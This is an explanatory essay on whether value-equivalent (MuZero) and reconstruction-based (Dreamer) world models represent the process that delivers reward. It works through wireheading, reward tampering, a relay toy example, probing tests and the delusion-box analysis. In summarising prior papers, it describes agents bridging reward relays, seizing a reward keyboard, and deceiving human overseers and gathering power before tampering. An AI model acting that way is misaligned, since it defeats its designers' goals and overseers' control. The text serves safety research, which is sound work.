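# Do value-equivalent and reconstruction-based world models represent the process that provides reward?

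## How reward reaches an agent that plans with a learned model

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that maximize the total of a numerical signal called the reward. Some agents also learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it. The reward can come from a few lines of code, a sensor, or a person pressing a button. A well-known argument about the safety of capable agents depends on whether the learned model represents that source.

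### States, rewards and values

The standard notation comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (2018). Time runs in steps. At step $t$, the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, is in a state $S_t$, and the agent chooses an action $A_t$. One step later, the agent receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, which is a single number, and the environment is in a new state $S_{t+1}$. In this formalism, a state includes everything about the past that affects the future. In practice, agents rarely receive the full state. They receive an observation, such as a camera image or a screenful of pixels, which may leave out much of it. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

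One of the chapter's examples is a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Each can earns a reward of 1, and a flat battery, after which somebody has to rescue the robot, costs 3. The robot's aim is to maximise the discounted return, which counts all future rewards and gives the later ones less weight:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

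The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a can collected three steps from now adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$ to the return, and collecting a can at every step forever gives a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the expected return from starting in that state and following $\pi$, $v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$.

### Planning with a learned model

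The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on the agent's actions. In the designs relevant here, the model first turns past observations into a latent state, a vector that summarises the situation. Given a hypothetical action, it then computes the next latent state, and a part of the model called the reward predictor outputs the expected reward. By repeating this step, the agent can simulate a possible future without acting in the real world.

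There are two common ways to turn such runs into behaviour. In tree search, the program starts from the present latent state, branches out over sequences of possible actions, and adds up the predicted rewards along each branch. It then adds an estimate of the value of the branch's last latent state to account for later rewards. The search returns to promising branches more often. The agent takes the action that comes out best, then starts a new search at the next step. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), plans in this way with a model that learns to predict only reward, value and policy. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules of Go, chess and shogi, without having those rules itself, and it set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

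The other way is to plan beforehand. The agent generates many imagined trajectories inside the model and trains a policy on them, so the policy can act in the real environment without search. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version of Dreamer, which learns this way from a model that predicts reward and reconstructs the agent's observations. With one configuration, it handled more than 150 tasks, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations.

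MuZero and Dreamer plan without access to the actual source of reward. MuZero's search adds up predicted rewards and values, and Dreamer improves its policy using predicted rewards. A plan can therefore exploit a fact about where reward comes from only if that fact has affected the predictions.

### From a soda can to a stored number

The textbook does not specify how reward reaches the can robot, so this example assumes ordinary hardware. An empty can drops into the bin, which is the fact about the world. A scale under the bin registers a few extra grams, which is the measurement. A small program, the evaluator, reads the scale, interprets the added weight as a can and outputs a 1. The 1 travels over the office network to the computer that runs the robot's learning algorithm. The algorithm saves it in a replay buffer, a store of past experience, with the camera image and action from the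 same step. Perhaps hours later, training draws that record from the buffer and moves the reward predictor's output slightly towards 1.

The reward-providing process is the external part of this chain: what is measured, the evaluator, and the transmission. The received reward is the number that arrives at the end, whatever caused it. The reward channel is the path by which that number enters the learning algorithm, separate from the observations. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses "reward process" for much the same thing: an implemented reward function, a mechanism that collects sensory data for it and, in some systems, a way for the user to update the function. Such updates can change the reward-providing process while the agent is still learning from it.

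After each episode, MuZero stores the trajectory of observations, actions and rewards. Schrittwieser and colleagues use the observed reward as the training target for the reward predictor, and no separate label records how that reward was produced.

*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) traces several quite different evaluators back to the people who built them. In Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward is a function that people wrote into the environment's code. In Go, the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but somebody had to choose a rule set that a computer can score, since the usual rule sets disagree in rare cases. OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota received a weighted combination of signals from the game. Dota experts designed the weights, and the team later adjusted them a handful of times. In other systems, a person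 gives the feedback directly, or the agent gets it from a learned model of human ratings, because people are noisy and inconsistent raters.

Textbook formalism folds all of this into one function. Sutton and Barto define the expected reward for an action in a state as

$$r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid S_{t-1}=s, A_{t-1}=a] = \sum_{r} r \sum_{s'} p(s', r \mid s, a)$$

where $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability that next state $s'$ and reward $r$ follow. For the mathematics this is enough. But suppose that dropping a can into the bin earns 0.9 on average. One can in ten may bounce out again, or the scale may miss one can in ten, and $r(s,a)$ is 0.9 in both cases. An engineer who cares about the difference can write the condition of the scale into the state, and then $r(s,a)$ takes different values for a working scale and a jammed one. The formalism allows that and does not require it. A learned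 reward predictor has the same latitude, which is where the trouble starts.

The chapter also places the computation of reward outside the agent by definition, because that computation sets the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The word "arbitrarily" leaves room for some influence. Sutton and Barto add that the boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, and that an agent may know how its reward is computed. This definition doesn't rule out a robot with an arm reaching its own scale. Even in a video game, a capable agent might be able to set the score directly: Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player execute arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves.

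### Wireheading

An agent wireheads when it raises its reward by acting on the process that provides the reward, instead of by bringing about what that process is meant to reward. The term alludes to experiments in the 1950s in which Olds and Milner put an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats kept pressing the button that switched on the current and forgot to eat and sleep. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives a machine example, in which a board-game agent tampers with the sensor that counts its score.

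*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalizes the idea. Let $u^*(s)$ be the true utility of state $s$, which the paper calls the inner reward. The agent never sees this utility. It receives the reward $r = d_s(u^*(s))$, where the function $d_s$ describes how the state of the world changes the signal. If nothing interferes, $d_s$ returns its input unchanged. If the agent has modified its reward sensor to always report 1, $d_s$ returns 1 for every input, and the received reward no longer depends on the utility.

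An agent can exploit a badly chosen reward without wireheading. A can robot that repeatedly takes a can out of the bin and drops it back in earns 1 each time because its builders rewarded the wrong thing, even though every link in the chain works as they designed it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes reward hacking in general as exploiting a measure that captures the goal badly, and wireheading as the special case in which the agent interferes with the measuring. The distinction is not sharp, as one of that paper's examples of reward hacking shows. A robotic gripper learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. This would also fit what Everitt and colleagues call RF-input tampering, which is improper influence on the information that the reward function gets. For the question of what a model represents,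 the label matters less than which link the action disturbs.

### The argument that depends on the model

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares a reward-seeking agent to a grizzly bear that performs for fish. Once the bear understands where the fish comes from, it can take the fish and has no reason to keep performing. Similarly, an agent that could overwrite the memory location that holds its reward would be justified in concluding that this is all it takes to perform perfectly in every future task. The paper argues that because humans who discovered the tampering would shut the agent down, it would have reason to deceive them and gather power before it acted.

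*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives an example in which an agent replaces its own reward function because its planning model includes a way to do so. The model contains an input terminal through which people can enter a new reward function. The terminal's initial function counts newly made paperclips, but the agent can use its actuators to type in one that gives a reward of $10^{10000}$ at every step whatever happens. The planner compares the two futures and chooses to type in the new function at the first time step. The terminal is in the planning model because the paper specifies it as part of the model. If it were replaced with a fixed function that counts paperclips, typing at the terminal would gain nothing within the model.

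The can robot example gives the same result with smaller numbers. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and suppose the robot normally collects a can every fifth step, for a return of $0.9^4/(1-0.9^5)$, about 1.6. Suppose it could instead spend three steps jamming the scale so that it registers a new can at every step from then on. If reward in the model depends on the scale's reading, jamming is worth $0.9^3/(1-0.9) = 7.29$, so the planner jams the scale. The planner keeps collecting cans if reward in the model depends on the cans in the bin, because jamming is then worth nothing. The difference in behavior comes from what each model represents as the cause of reward, not from planning ability.

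*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) makes the dependence explicit with an agent that weighs many candidate models of the world by their probability. In one model, reward equals whatever number somebody enters at a certain keyboard, and optimal behaviour includes taking over the keyboard if that is feasible. In another, reward equals the satisfaction of the human operators, who would presumably not be pleased if the agent seized the keyboard. An agent that gave both models some weight would gain from trying the takeover once, to learn which was right. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne later built a fuller argument on a contrast of this kind. The 2020 paper assumes, however, that the agent's class of models is rich enough to include a high-fidelity copy of the world with the keyboard in it. MuZero and Dreamer begin with a neural network and a training objective rather than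 a list of such hypotheses, so whatever their models contain comes from training.

### Two first guesses

When reward reaches the agent through a channel separate from its observations, does training lead a world model to represent the process that provides the reward? People new to this question tend to find the answer obvious, but they disagree about what it is. The question arises for value-equivalent models such as MuZero's, which only have to give the same value calculations as the real environment, and for reconstruction-based models such as Dreamer's, which also have to regenerate the observations.

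One guess is that a model trained only on reward must learn where reward comes from. MuZero's training targets are all either reward or quantities derived from it. The reward-providing process produces the reward the agent receives, so the best possible predictor of that reward would seem to be a simulation of the process. On this view, reconstruction looks like a distraction. Schrittwieser and colleagues object that earlier models spend most of their capacity on potentially irrelevant detail, and a model that has to reconstruct the office wallpaper has less capacity left to represent the scale.

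A value-equivalent model might instead learn only the reward number. A reward of 1 is the same training target whether a scale, a program or a person produced it, so distinguishing these sources does not improve the model's training score. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), a plain-language account of the system, explains the design by saying that it is more useful to know that an umbrella will keep you dry than to model the pattern of raindrops. The process that produces the reward may well be another detail the model can leave out. If so, a reconstruction-based model would be more likely to represent that process, at least where the scale is in the camera's view, because the model has to reproduce the scale as part of the image.

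Each guess is partly right. To predict reward well across many situations, a model has to track whatever makes the reward differ between them. That can include links further back in the chain that leads to the reward, but it doesn't have to include any particular link. For example, if the scale worked throughout the robot's training, its reading rose with the number of cans in the bin, so a model that tracked only one of the two would have predicted every reward correctly.

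## What counts as representing the reward-providing process

Take the can robot's model that tracks only the cans in the bin and predicts every reward correctly while the scale works. Some readers will say that it represents how reward arises, and others will object that nothing in it corresponds to the scale. They agree about the model and disagree about the word. It helps to separate four grades of representation, from the least demanding to the most:

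1. The model predicts the received reward on familiar data, meaning situations like those in its training data.
2. The model's latent state carries a variable that correlates with the state of the mechanism, such as whether the scale is working or jammed.
3. The model uses that variable to predict reward.
4. The model predicts correctly how reward changes when something alters the mechanism, and which actions alter it.

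The mechanism can be any link in the reward-providing process, and a model can have different grades for different links. For example, the robot's model might accurately predict how dropping a can changes the scale's reading but contain nothing about the network that carries the 1. The wireheading argument holds only if the model reaches grade 4 for at least one link that the agent can affect, such as the scale, which the can robot could jam.

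### The relay example

The can robot has too many parts for exact calculation, so this section uses a smaller environment. It contains a box, which is either in place or not, and a relay that carries the reward signal, which is either intact or bridged, so there are four states. The agent has three actions. "Work" puts the box in place at the next step with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it out of place. "Wait" and "Bridge" both leave the box out of place, and "Bridge" also permanently bridges the relay.

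If the relay was intact before the action, the agent receives a reward of 1 when the box ends the step in place and 0 otherwise. If the relay was already bridged, the agent receives 1 whatever happens to the box.

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that starts with an intact relay and always works has an expected return of $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. An agent that bridges at once gets 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a return of $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$. The last column below gives the expected return from taking each action once and then acting optimally.

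| Relay before the action | Action | Chance that the box ends in place | Expected reward | Relay afterwards | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Work | 0.6 | 0.6 | Intact | 8.7 |
| Intact | Wait | 0 | 0 | Intact | 8.1 |
| Intact | Bridge | 0 | 0 | Bridged | 9 |
| Bridged | Work | 0.6 | 1 | Bridged | 10 |
| Bridged | Wait or bridge | 0 | 1 | Bridged | 10 |

Working for one step before bridging therefore lowers the return by 0.3. Bridging yields a higher return than permanent work only if the agent gives enough weight to later rewards, because $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds $0.6/(1-\gamma)$ only when $\gamma$ is above 0.6. There is no column for the box's position before the action because it affects neither the next position nor the reward.

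Everitt and colleagues describe the same situation in general terms. They write the reward as $R(S_t; \Theta^R)$, where the parameter $\Theta^R$ determines which reward function is in force and can change in the environments they study. The relay corresponds to $\Theta^R$. Their definition of tampering with a reward function includes changing the program's output as well as its source code, so bridging the relay would count.

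The example leaves open what the agent observes. The relay might sit in plain view of the camera or inside a closed cabinet.

### Testing for each grade

To test for grade 1, the experimenter runs the model on fresh episodes from the training policies and measures the error between predicted and received reward. The restriction to familiar data matters in practice. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju et al., 2024) measured the errors of trained MuZero models on 500 recent games and 500 games from the beginning of training, and the errors were generally larger on the early games.

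Low error is weak evidence that a model represents the mechanism, though. If an agent always works, and the relay is bridged in one step out of every hundred, the reward is almost as predictable without the relay as with it. Like MuZero's model, this agent's model has to predict the reward before the box's new position is known. A model with full information about the relay has a mean squared error of at least $0.99 \times 0.24 = 0.2376$, because whether the work succeeds is random. A model that leaves out the relay can do no better than predict the average reward, 0.604, at every step, which gives an error of 0.2392. The two errors differ by less than one per cent, and they are identical if the relay is intact throughout the data.

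The usual test for grade 2 is probing. An experimenter records latent states together with the true condition of the relay, then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict that condition from the latent vector. If the probe works on fresh episodes, the latent vector contains information about the relay's condition, but possibly only because it records past actions. In the relay example, the relay is bridged exactly when the agent chose "bridge" at some earlier step, so a memory of past actions would be enough to give the probe a perfect score.

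The same ambiguity occurs in Atari games. *Graying the black box* (2016), a study of trained game-playing networks, points out that after an agent clears the first screen of Breakout, it meets a second that differs only in the accumulated score. A network might encode the score digits just to track which screen it is on, so a probe that recovers the score would not be evidence that the network uses it to predict the next reward. A probe also needs training examples of both conditions, so it cannot be trained if nobody ever bridges the relay.

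Testing for grade 3 requires editing the latent state. The experimenter takes a latent state from an episode with an intact relay, changes it until the probe reads "bridged", keeps everything else the same, and checks the predicted reward for "wait". In a model at grade 3, the prediction rises from 0 to 1. If it stays at 0, the variable serves some other purpose. In a reconstruction-based model, the decoder might use the variable to draw the relay while the reward predictor does not use it. A clumsy edit can produce a vector unlike any that occurs in normal operation, in which case the model's output is weak evidence either way. A safer edit copies the relevant part of the vector from an episode in which the relay was bridged.

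Grade 4 requires two tests. In the first, the experimenter alters the mechanism itself in a way that the training data never included, which is called a held-out intervention, and compares the model's predictions with what happens. In the relay example, the experimenter could bridge the relay by hand before the episode starts, with the relay in view. A model that relies on a memory of the agent's own actions then predicts 0 for "wait", but the agent receives 1. In the second test, the experimenter simulates "bridge" followed by "wait" inside the model and checks that the predicted reward on the second step is 1. A model could pass the first test and fail the second. It would correctly predict a reward of 1 at every step for a bridged relay, but no plan simulated in it would lead from an intact relay to a bridged one, so planning would never produce the value of 9.

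*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes an experiment that shows how far apart grade 1 and grade 4 can be. The experiment used reward models, which are networks that output a reward for a given transition and do no planning. In the simplest environment, an agent moves on an 11 × 11 grid towards a goal block, which appears at random in the top left or the bottom right corner, and receives 1 when it covers the block. The environment's code checks whether the agent now covers a goal block that was visible one step earlier. Michaud and colleagues trained a network on pairs of images, before and after each move, with the true reward as the target. The network's output closely matched the true reward.

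The network had learned a different rule. A saliency map, which measures how strongly each pixel affects the output, indicated that the network depended almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it output 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere in that image and 1 if none was. This rule works in training because the agent hides the goal block by standing on it. They tested the guess on handmade images. When they deleted the goal block, the network output about 1 instead of the correct 0. When they put a goal in each corner and the agent on one of them, it output about 0 instead of the correct 1. When they added many goal blocks, it output a large negative number.

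They then trained policies on this faulty reward model in an environment with two goals, and the policies did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The predicted rewards had shifted, but they were still slightly higher for reaching a goal than for not reaching one. Different reward functions can favour the same behaviour. For example, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, doesn't change the optimal policy. Michaud and colleagues note that the reward model would fail in an environment with an object that removes all goal blocks when the agent reaches it. The agent would go straight to that object and get a true return of 0.

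So an experimenter can't determine the grade from the agent's behavior. The relay example has the same problem in reverse. With a discount factor of 0.5, permanent work is worth 1.2 and bridging immediately is worth 1, so an agent with a perfect model of the relay would keep working, just as an agent whose model contains no relay would.

### How a fixed mechanism disappears into the weights

The received reward is $r = f(x, m)$, where $x$ is the facts that the process measures and $m$ is the condition of the mechanism. In the relay example, $x$ is the box's position at the end of the step and $m$ is the condition of the relay before the action. If $m$ has the same value $m_0$ throughout training, the model can predict the training rewards using only $g(x) = f(x, m_0)$, a function of the measured facts alone. If the relay is always intact, $g$ is 1 when the box is in place and 0 when it is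 not.

Training stores $g$ in the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. The weights are the same for every input and stay fixed during planning. The latent state changes from one simulated step to the next, and a simulated action can change only what that state encodes. If the relay's good condition is built into the weights, the model has no latent variable that "bridge" could switch, so the mechanism cannot change during planning.

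One could still reasonably say that such a model represents the mechanism in the grade 1 sense, since its weights compute what the mechanism computes. But even this can be too generous. In the grid experiment, the network's function agreed with the environment's code on the training data but not on inputs close to it.

The weights can also adapt when the mechanism changes. Suppose somebody permanently bridges the relay halfway through training. Every later record in the replay buffer has a reward of 1, the old records gradually drop out, and the reward predictor's output drifts towards 1 for every input. The model has adapted to the bridged relay, but it has no variable for the relay's condition and could not simulate a repair. Training encourages such a variable only when one set of weights has to handle both conditions.

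### How reward is computed in common training environments

Researchers have mostly trained MuZero and Dreamer in games and simulators. People built the reward-providing process in each, so we can say which of its links the agent can see, which ones ever vary, and which ones the agent can affect.

#### Atari

The standard interface is the Arcade Learning Environment, a program built around an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes a game-handling layer that identifies the accumulated score. The reward is defined separately for each game and is typically the change in score from one frame to the next. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) explains that each game needs its own code because the score has to be extracted from the console's 128 bytes of memory. For a related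 emulator interface, the Farama Foundation's *Game Integration* gives an example file that lists the memory address, length in bytes and number format of a game's score. The Arcade Learning Environment's game-handling layer returns the reward separately from the observation, which, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), can be the screen, the contents of memory or both.

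Many agents also transform the reward before learning from it. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) reports that almost all of them normalize it in some way. Some divide it by the size of the first nonzero reward, and others keep only its sign, so small and large gains both become 1. MuZero rescales its targets with an invertible function, which loses no information.

The score in memory determines both the reward and the digits shown on the screen. The digits are therefore better described as a second effect of the same cause than as part of the reward-providing process, and painting over them would leave the reward unchanged. MuZero's input in Atari includes the digits, since it consists of the last 32 frames in colour, shrunk to 96 × 96 pixels, and the last 32 actions, with no past rewards. Other set-ups hide them. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning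 for Atari Games* (2019) notes that a common kind of preprocessing removes the score from the image in most games, while the reward still arrives. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers blacked out the score in all seven of their games because a network could have used it to infer the reward trivially.

That worry was justified in at least one game. Michaud and colleagues also trained reward models on Atari, blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the output changed. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the most important region was the score display. The network did not have to read the digits, only detect that some pixels there had changed. In Breakout, the most important region was the ball, because the score display updates one step after the reward, too late to help predict it. When they removed the score from the image, the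 predictions for Breakout stayed the same and those for Seaquest became much noisier.

In terms of the grades, the Seaquest network had an input that correlated with the score in memory, and its output depended on that input. It failed when an intervention made the digits differ from the score in memory. A world model that learned the same shortcut would represent the score display, even though it would appear to represent the reward-providing process.

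The links that follow the score never vary in ordinary training, because the same code reads the same bytes in every episode. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* describes game modes and difficulty levels that a researcher can set, but these change the game that produces the score, not the code that reads it. The agent affects the score by playing, through 18 joystick actions. Even if a bug in a game let the agent write directly to the console's memory, as in the Super Mario case, it could falsify the score but not change the code that reads it, which runs outside the emulated console. A researcher could easily vary this code. Bellemare and colleagues let users add a game by writing a short piece of code with its reward function, and the emulator can save its complete state and return to it later. A researcher could therefore make a very clean intervention by starting two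 reward functions from exactly the same moment of play.

#### Simulated robot control

In the usual benchmarks for simulated robots, a function in the task's code computes the reward from the positions, angles, speeds and contacts in the simulator's state. A walking task might reward the torso's height and forward speed. Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on 18 such tasks in which the agent received a vector of measurements from the robot's body, and on 20 in which it received only camera images.

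Much of what the function measures is visible in either version, although a model has to infer speed from several images. The function itself is invisible and stays the same throughout a task. The agent can influence reward only by moving the robot, which changes the function's inputs. The gripper's camera trick wouldn't increase reward here, because the function takes the object's position from the simulator, not the camera image. This is a strength of these benchmarks for safety, but it also means they contain no faulty measurements from which a model could learn what one looks like.

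#### Go

When a game of Go ends, a program applies the scoring rules to the final position. Schrittwieser and colleagues turn the result into a reward of −1, 0 or 1 at the last step. For board games, they leave the reward term out of the training objective and train MuZero's value prediction directly on the final outcome. The relevant prediction error for grade 1 is therefore the error in the value.

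The agent sees the stones from the last eight turns but not the rule that counts them. On the smaller Go board that Guei and colleagues used, the input has 18 layers, 16 for the stones over those eight turns and two for whose turn it is. The counting rule includes komi, the points that White gets as compensation for moving second. If komi is fixed, a model can learn it in its weights along with the rest of the rule. Changing komi between games would be a simple held-out intervention, since it can turn a narrow win into a loss with the same stones on the board. A model with the usual input couldn't detect the change. Players can affect the position and end the game by passing, but they can't change the counting rule.

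#### Minecraft

Minecraft is the only one of the four tasks in which part of the evaluator's own state changes during play. Hafner and colleagues give a reward of 1 for each of 12 items, from a log and a plank to an iron pickaxe and a diamond, but only once per item in each episode. Predicting the reward for a log therefore requires knowing whether the evaluator has already given a reward for one in that episode. The agent also loses 0.01 for each heart of health it loses and gains 0.01 for each heart it regains.

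The agent receives a 64 × 64 image, its current health, an inventory of more than 400 kinds of item, and a vector with the largest number of each item it has held since the episode began. Hafner and colleagues included the vector to tell the agent which milestones it has reached. For the milestone items, the vector amounts to a copy of the evaluator's record. The record varies in every episode, the agent's actions change it, and the reward depends on it. A model that predicts reward well in this task has to track the record and use it, which is grade 3. If the model also predicts that picking up a log uses up the reward for logs, it meets both halves of grade 4 for this one link.

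Other parts of the reward process in the Minecraft task stay fixed. The original environment ended the episode when the player broke diamond ore, often before the diamond reached the inventory, so many successful episodes missed the final reward. Hafner and colleagues removed that rule before training, so no Dreamer model encountered it. If they had switched the rule on in some episodes and off in others, with an on-screen sign showing which, breaking the ore would have led to different rewards in the two cases. A model would then have needed a variable for whether the rule was on to predict the reward.

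## Whether a separate reward channel hides the process from the model

A short argument seems to settle the question for MuZero and Dreamer alike:

- Reward reaches the agent outside its observations.
- A model can learn only from its inputs and its training targets.
- The target is a bare number, which carries no information about where it came from.
- The process that produced the number therefore stays out of the model.

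The claim about inputs and targets holds for a network that starts from random weights, but the claims about separation and bare numbers hold only in some environments.

In many Atari games, the score on the screen changes when a reward arrives, so the image gives MuZero information about a reward that is also sent through a separate channel. In the relay example, a lamp wired to the relay's signal would do the same. The separation is more complete in the simulated robot tasks, because nothing in the camera image shows the reward that the task's code has just issued.

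A single reward of 1 carries no information about its origin, but training pairs each reward with the observations and actions that came before it, and the pairing can carry a lot. Suppose the relay is in plain view, the data include some steps on which the agent waited and still received 1, and a strip of metal lies across the relay on all of those steps. A network can't predict these rewards without representing the strip, so training pushes the encoder to represent it, even though the target is only a number.

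Schrittwieser and colleagues dealt with two milder cases of this in MuZero. They included past actions in the Atari input because an action there does not always have a visible effect. For chess, they extended the input from the last 8 positions to the last 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly. A draw can depend on earlier play, such as a repeated position, so the same arrangement of pieces can lead to different results. With a shorter history, the network would have had to average over those results.

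MuZero's Atari input covers only the last 32 steps. If the agent bridges a relay inside a closed cabinet, the input 32 steps later is the same as if nobody had touched the relay. Dreamer carries a recurrent state forward from the start of the episode, so it could retain evidence of the change for longer.

The argument does hold for a link whose condition leaves no trace in the observations or the agent's actions. For example, a technician might bridge the relay overnight and close the cabinet. The rewards are then the only evidence left, and whether the agent detects the change depends on how it uses them.

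### Reward as a target and reward as an input

Reward can play two roles in a learning agent. When it is a training target, the algorithm compares the predicted reward with the received one and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. When it is an input, the network receives the last reward along with the next observation and updates its latent state, so every later prediction can depend on that reward without any change to the weights.

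In MuZero, reward is only a target. The model computes its latent states as

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k)$$

where $h_\theta$ encodes the observations and $g_\theta$ takes one simulated step with action $a^k$. The received reward, which Schrittwieser and colleagues write as $u$, appears in neither equation. It appears in the loss, in a term $l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k_t)$ that penalises the gap between received and predicted reward, and in the targets for the value. Hafner and colleagues' equations for Dreamer have the same layout. The recurrent state depends on its own previous value, the previous latent sample and the previous action, the encoder adds the current observation, and the model predicts reward from the result. An engineer could easily list the last reward among the observations, but the published designs do not require it.

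Other agents do take reward as an input. RL² (Duan et al., 2016) feeds a recurrent network the last action and reward at every step, so that it can identify the current task, out of many possible ones, within a few episodes. Agent57, DeepMind's Atari agent from 2020, also receives the last reward with each screen. Neither agent plans with a world model, but a world model could take the same input.

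The older theoretical literature treats reward as an input by default. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* calls everything the environment sends to the agent "perceptions" and divides these into rewards and observations. The agent therefore perceives reward even though it is separate from the observations.

### Inferring a bridged relay from surprising rewards

The relay example shows what the missing input costs. Suppose both the relay and the box are out of sight, and somebody has bridged the relay before one episode in a hundred. The agent works at every step, which pays 1 with probability 0.6 if the relay is intact and always if it is bridged. After $n$ rewards in a row, Bayes' rule gives

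$$P(\text{bridged} \mid n \text{ rewards}) = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.6^n}$$

After five rewards in a row for work, the probability that the relay is not intact is $0.01/(0.01 + 0.0770)$, or about 11.5 per cent. It takes nine in a row to get just past 50 per cent. A single step of work with a reward of 0 proves that the relay is intact. Waiting is a much better test, because an intact relay never gives a reward for it, so one reward while waiting proves that the relay is not intact.

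A world model that receives past rewards as input could learn to make these updates. Its predicted reward for waiting would start at 0.01, rise to 0.115 after five rewarded steps of work, and jump to 1 after one rewarded wait.

A model without that input predicts 0.01 for waiting and 0.604 for working at every step, even after a hundred rewarded waits in a row. More training or a larger network would not help, because these are the best predictions it can make from its input.

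The calculation changes if the agent can see the box, because a reward with the box out of place then proves that the relay is bridged. A reward with the box in place is no evidence either way, since both kinds of relay give one. Work fails four times in ten, so in a bridged episode the proof takes an average of 2.5 steps of work, provided that the model has the reward to compare with the picture.

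A score on the screen can stand in for the missing input, but it can reveal only changes made before the path to the screen splits from the path to reward. If somebody changes the code that turns the score in an Atari console's memory into reward, the digits on the screen look normal and the model's input contains no sign of the change.

### Theoretical agents that condition on reward

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, is the extreme case of an agent with reward in its input. Its hypotheses about the world are computer programs. In the formulation in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), each observation is a pair, $o_t = \langle \tilde{o}_t, r_t \rangle$, where $r_t$ is the reward and $\tilde{o}_t$ is everything else. A program is kept only if, given the agent's past actions, it outputs the entire history of these pairs. Each remaining program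 $q$ has weight $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is its length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight.

AIXI considers every possible program, including some that simulate a room with a relay in it. Two programs that output identical images but different rewards are rival hypotheses, and a single reward can rule out whichever one predicted it incorrectly. AIXI needs no special design to include these hypotheses, but considering every program also makes it impossible to run on any computer.

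Ring and Orseau used a version of this agent to study wireheading. They put a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. The agent's action consists of an ordinary action and a small program, which the box applies to whatever the environment sends back before the agent receives it. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but the reinforcement-learning agent reprograms it to return a reward of 1 at every step.

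They also work out how convinced the agent has to be. Let $P$ be the probability that the environment contains a working delusion box, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward without using it. Using the box earns at least $P$ per step. Not using it earns at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$, on the generous assumption that ordinary behaviour earns the maximum in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

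$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

In the relay example, where steady work averages 0.6, the bound is 71 per cent. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as sure as it needs to be.

Their reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only the reward and still receives accurate information about everything else. Two other agents in the paper, which pursue a goal defined on observations or try to predict their inputs, have to falsify their observations, which blinds them. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about tampering with the information that a reward function gets. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, taping a picture over the lens also blocks the agent's view, but if they have separate cameras, the agent can cover the reward function's lens and still see. So a separate reward path, which was supposed to hide the process from the agent, can also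 let the agent tamper with the process without losing other information.

Everitt and colleagues analyse these incentives with causal influence diagrams. A diagram has a node for each action, reward and relevant fact about the world, and arrows from each node to the nodes it can affect. An agent can have reason to influence a fact only if the fact lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to a reward. In an ordinary diagram, actions affect states and states affect rewards. Everitt and colleagues add a node at each time step for $\Theta^R$, the changeable reward function, which creates a path from action to reward function to reward. In the relay example, the path runs from "bridge" through the relay's condition to the next reward.

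In one of their examples, an agent moves around a grid and pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. One tile stores the reward for diamonds and another stores the reward for rocks. Each reward is −1 or +1 and flips whenever the agent steps on its tile. The users want only diamonds, but the agent receives the most reward by setting both values to +1 and collecting rocks as well.

When a diagram includes reward parameters that the agent does not know, Everitt and colleagues draw arrows from past rewards to later actions, because those rewards carry essential information about the parameters. MuZero and Dreamer lack these arrows unless the screen happens to show the rewards. A path in a diagram describes the environment, so it shows that an agent could gain by changing the reward function, but not whether a particular learned model contains the path.

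### The number on the box

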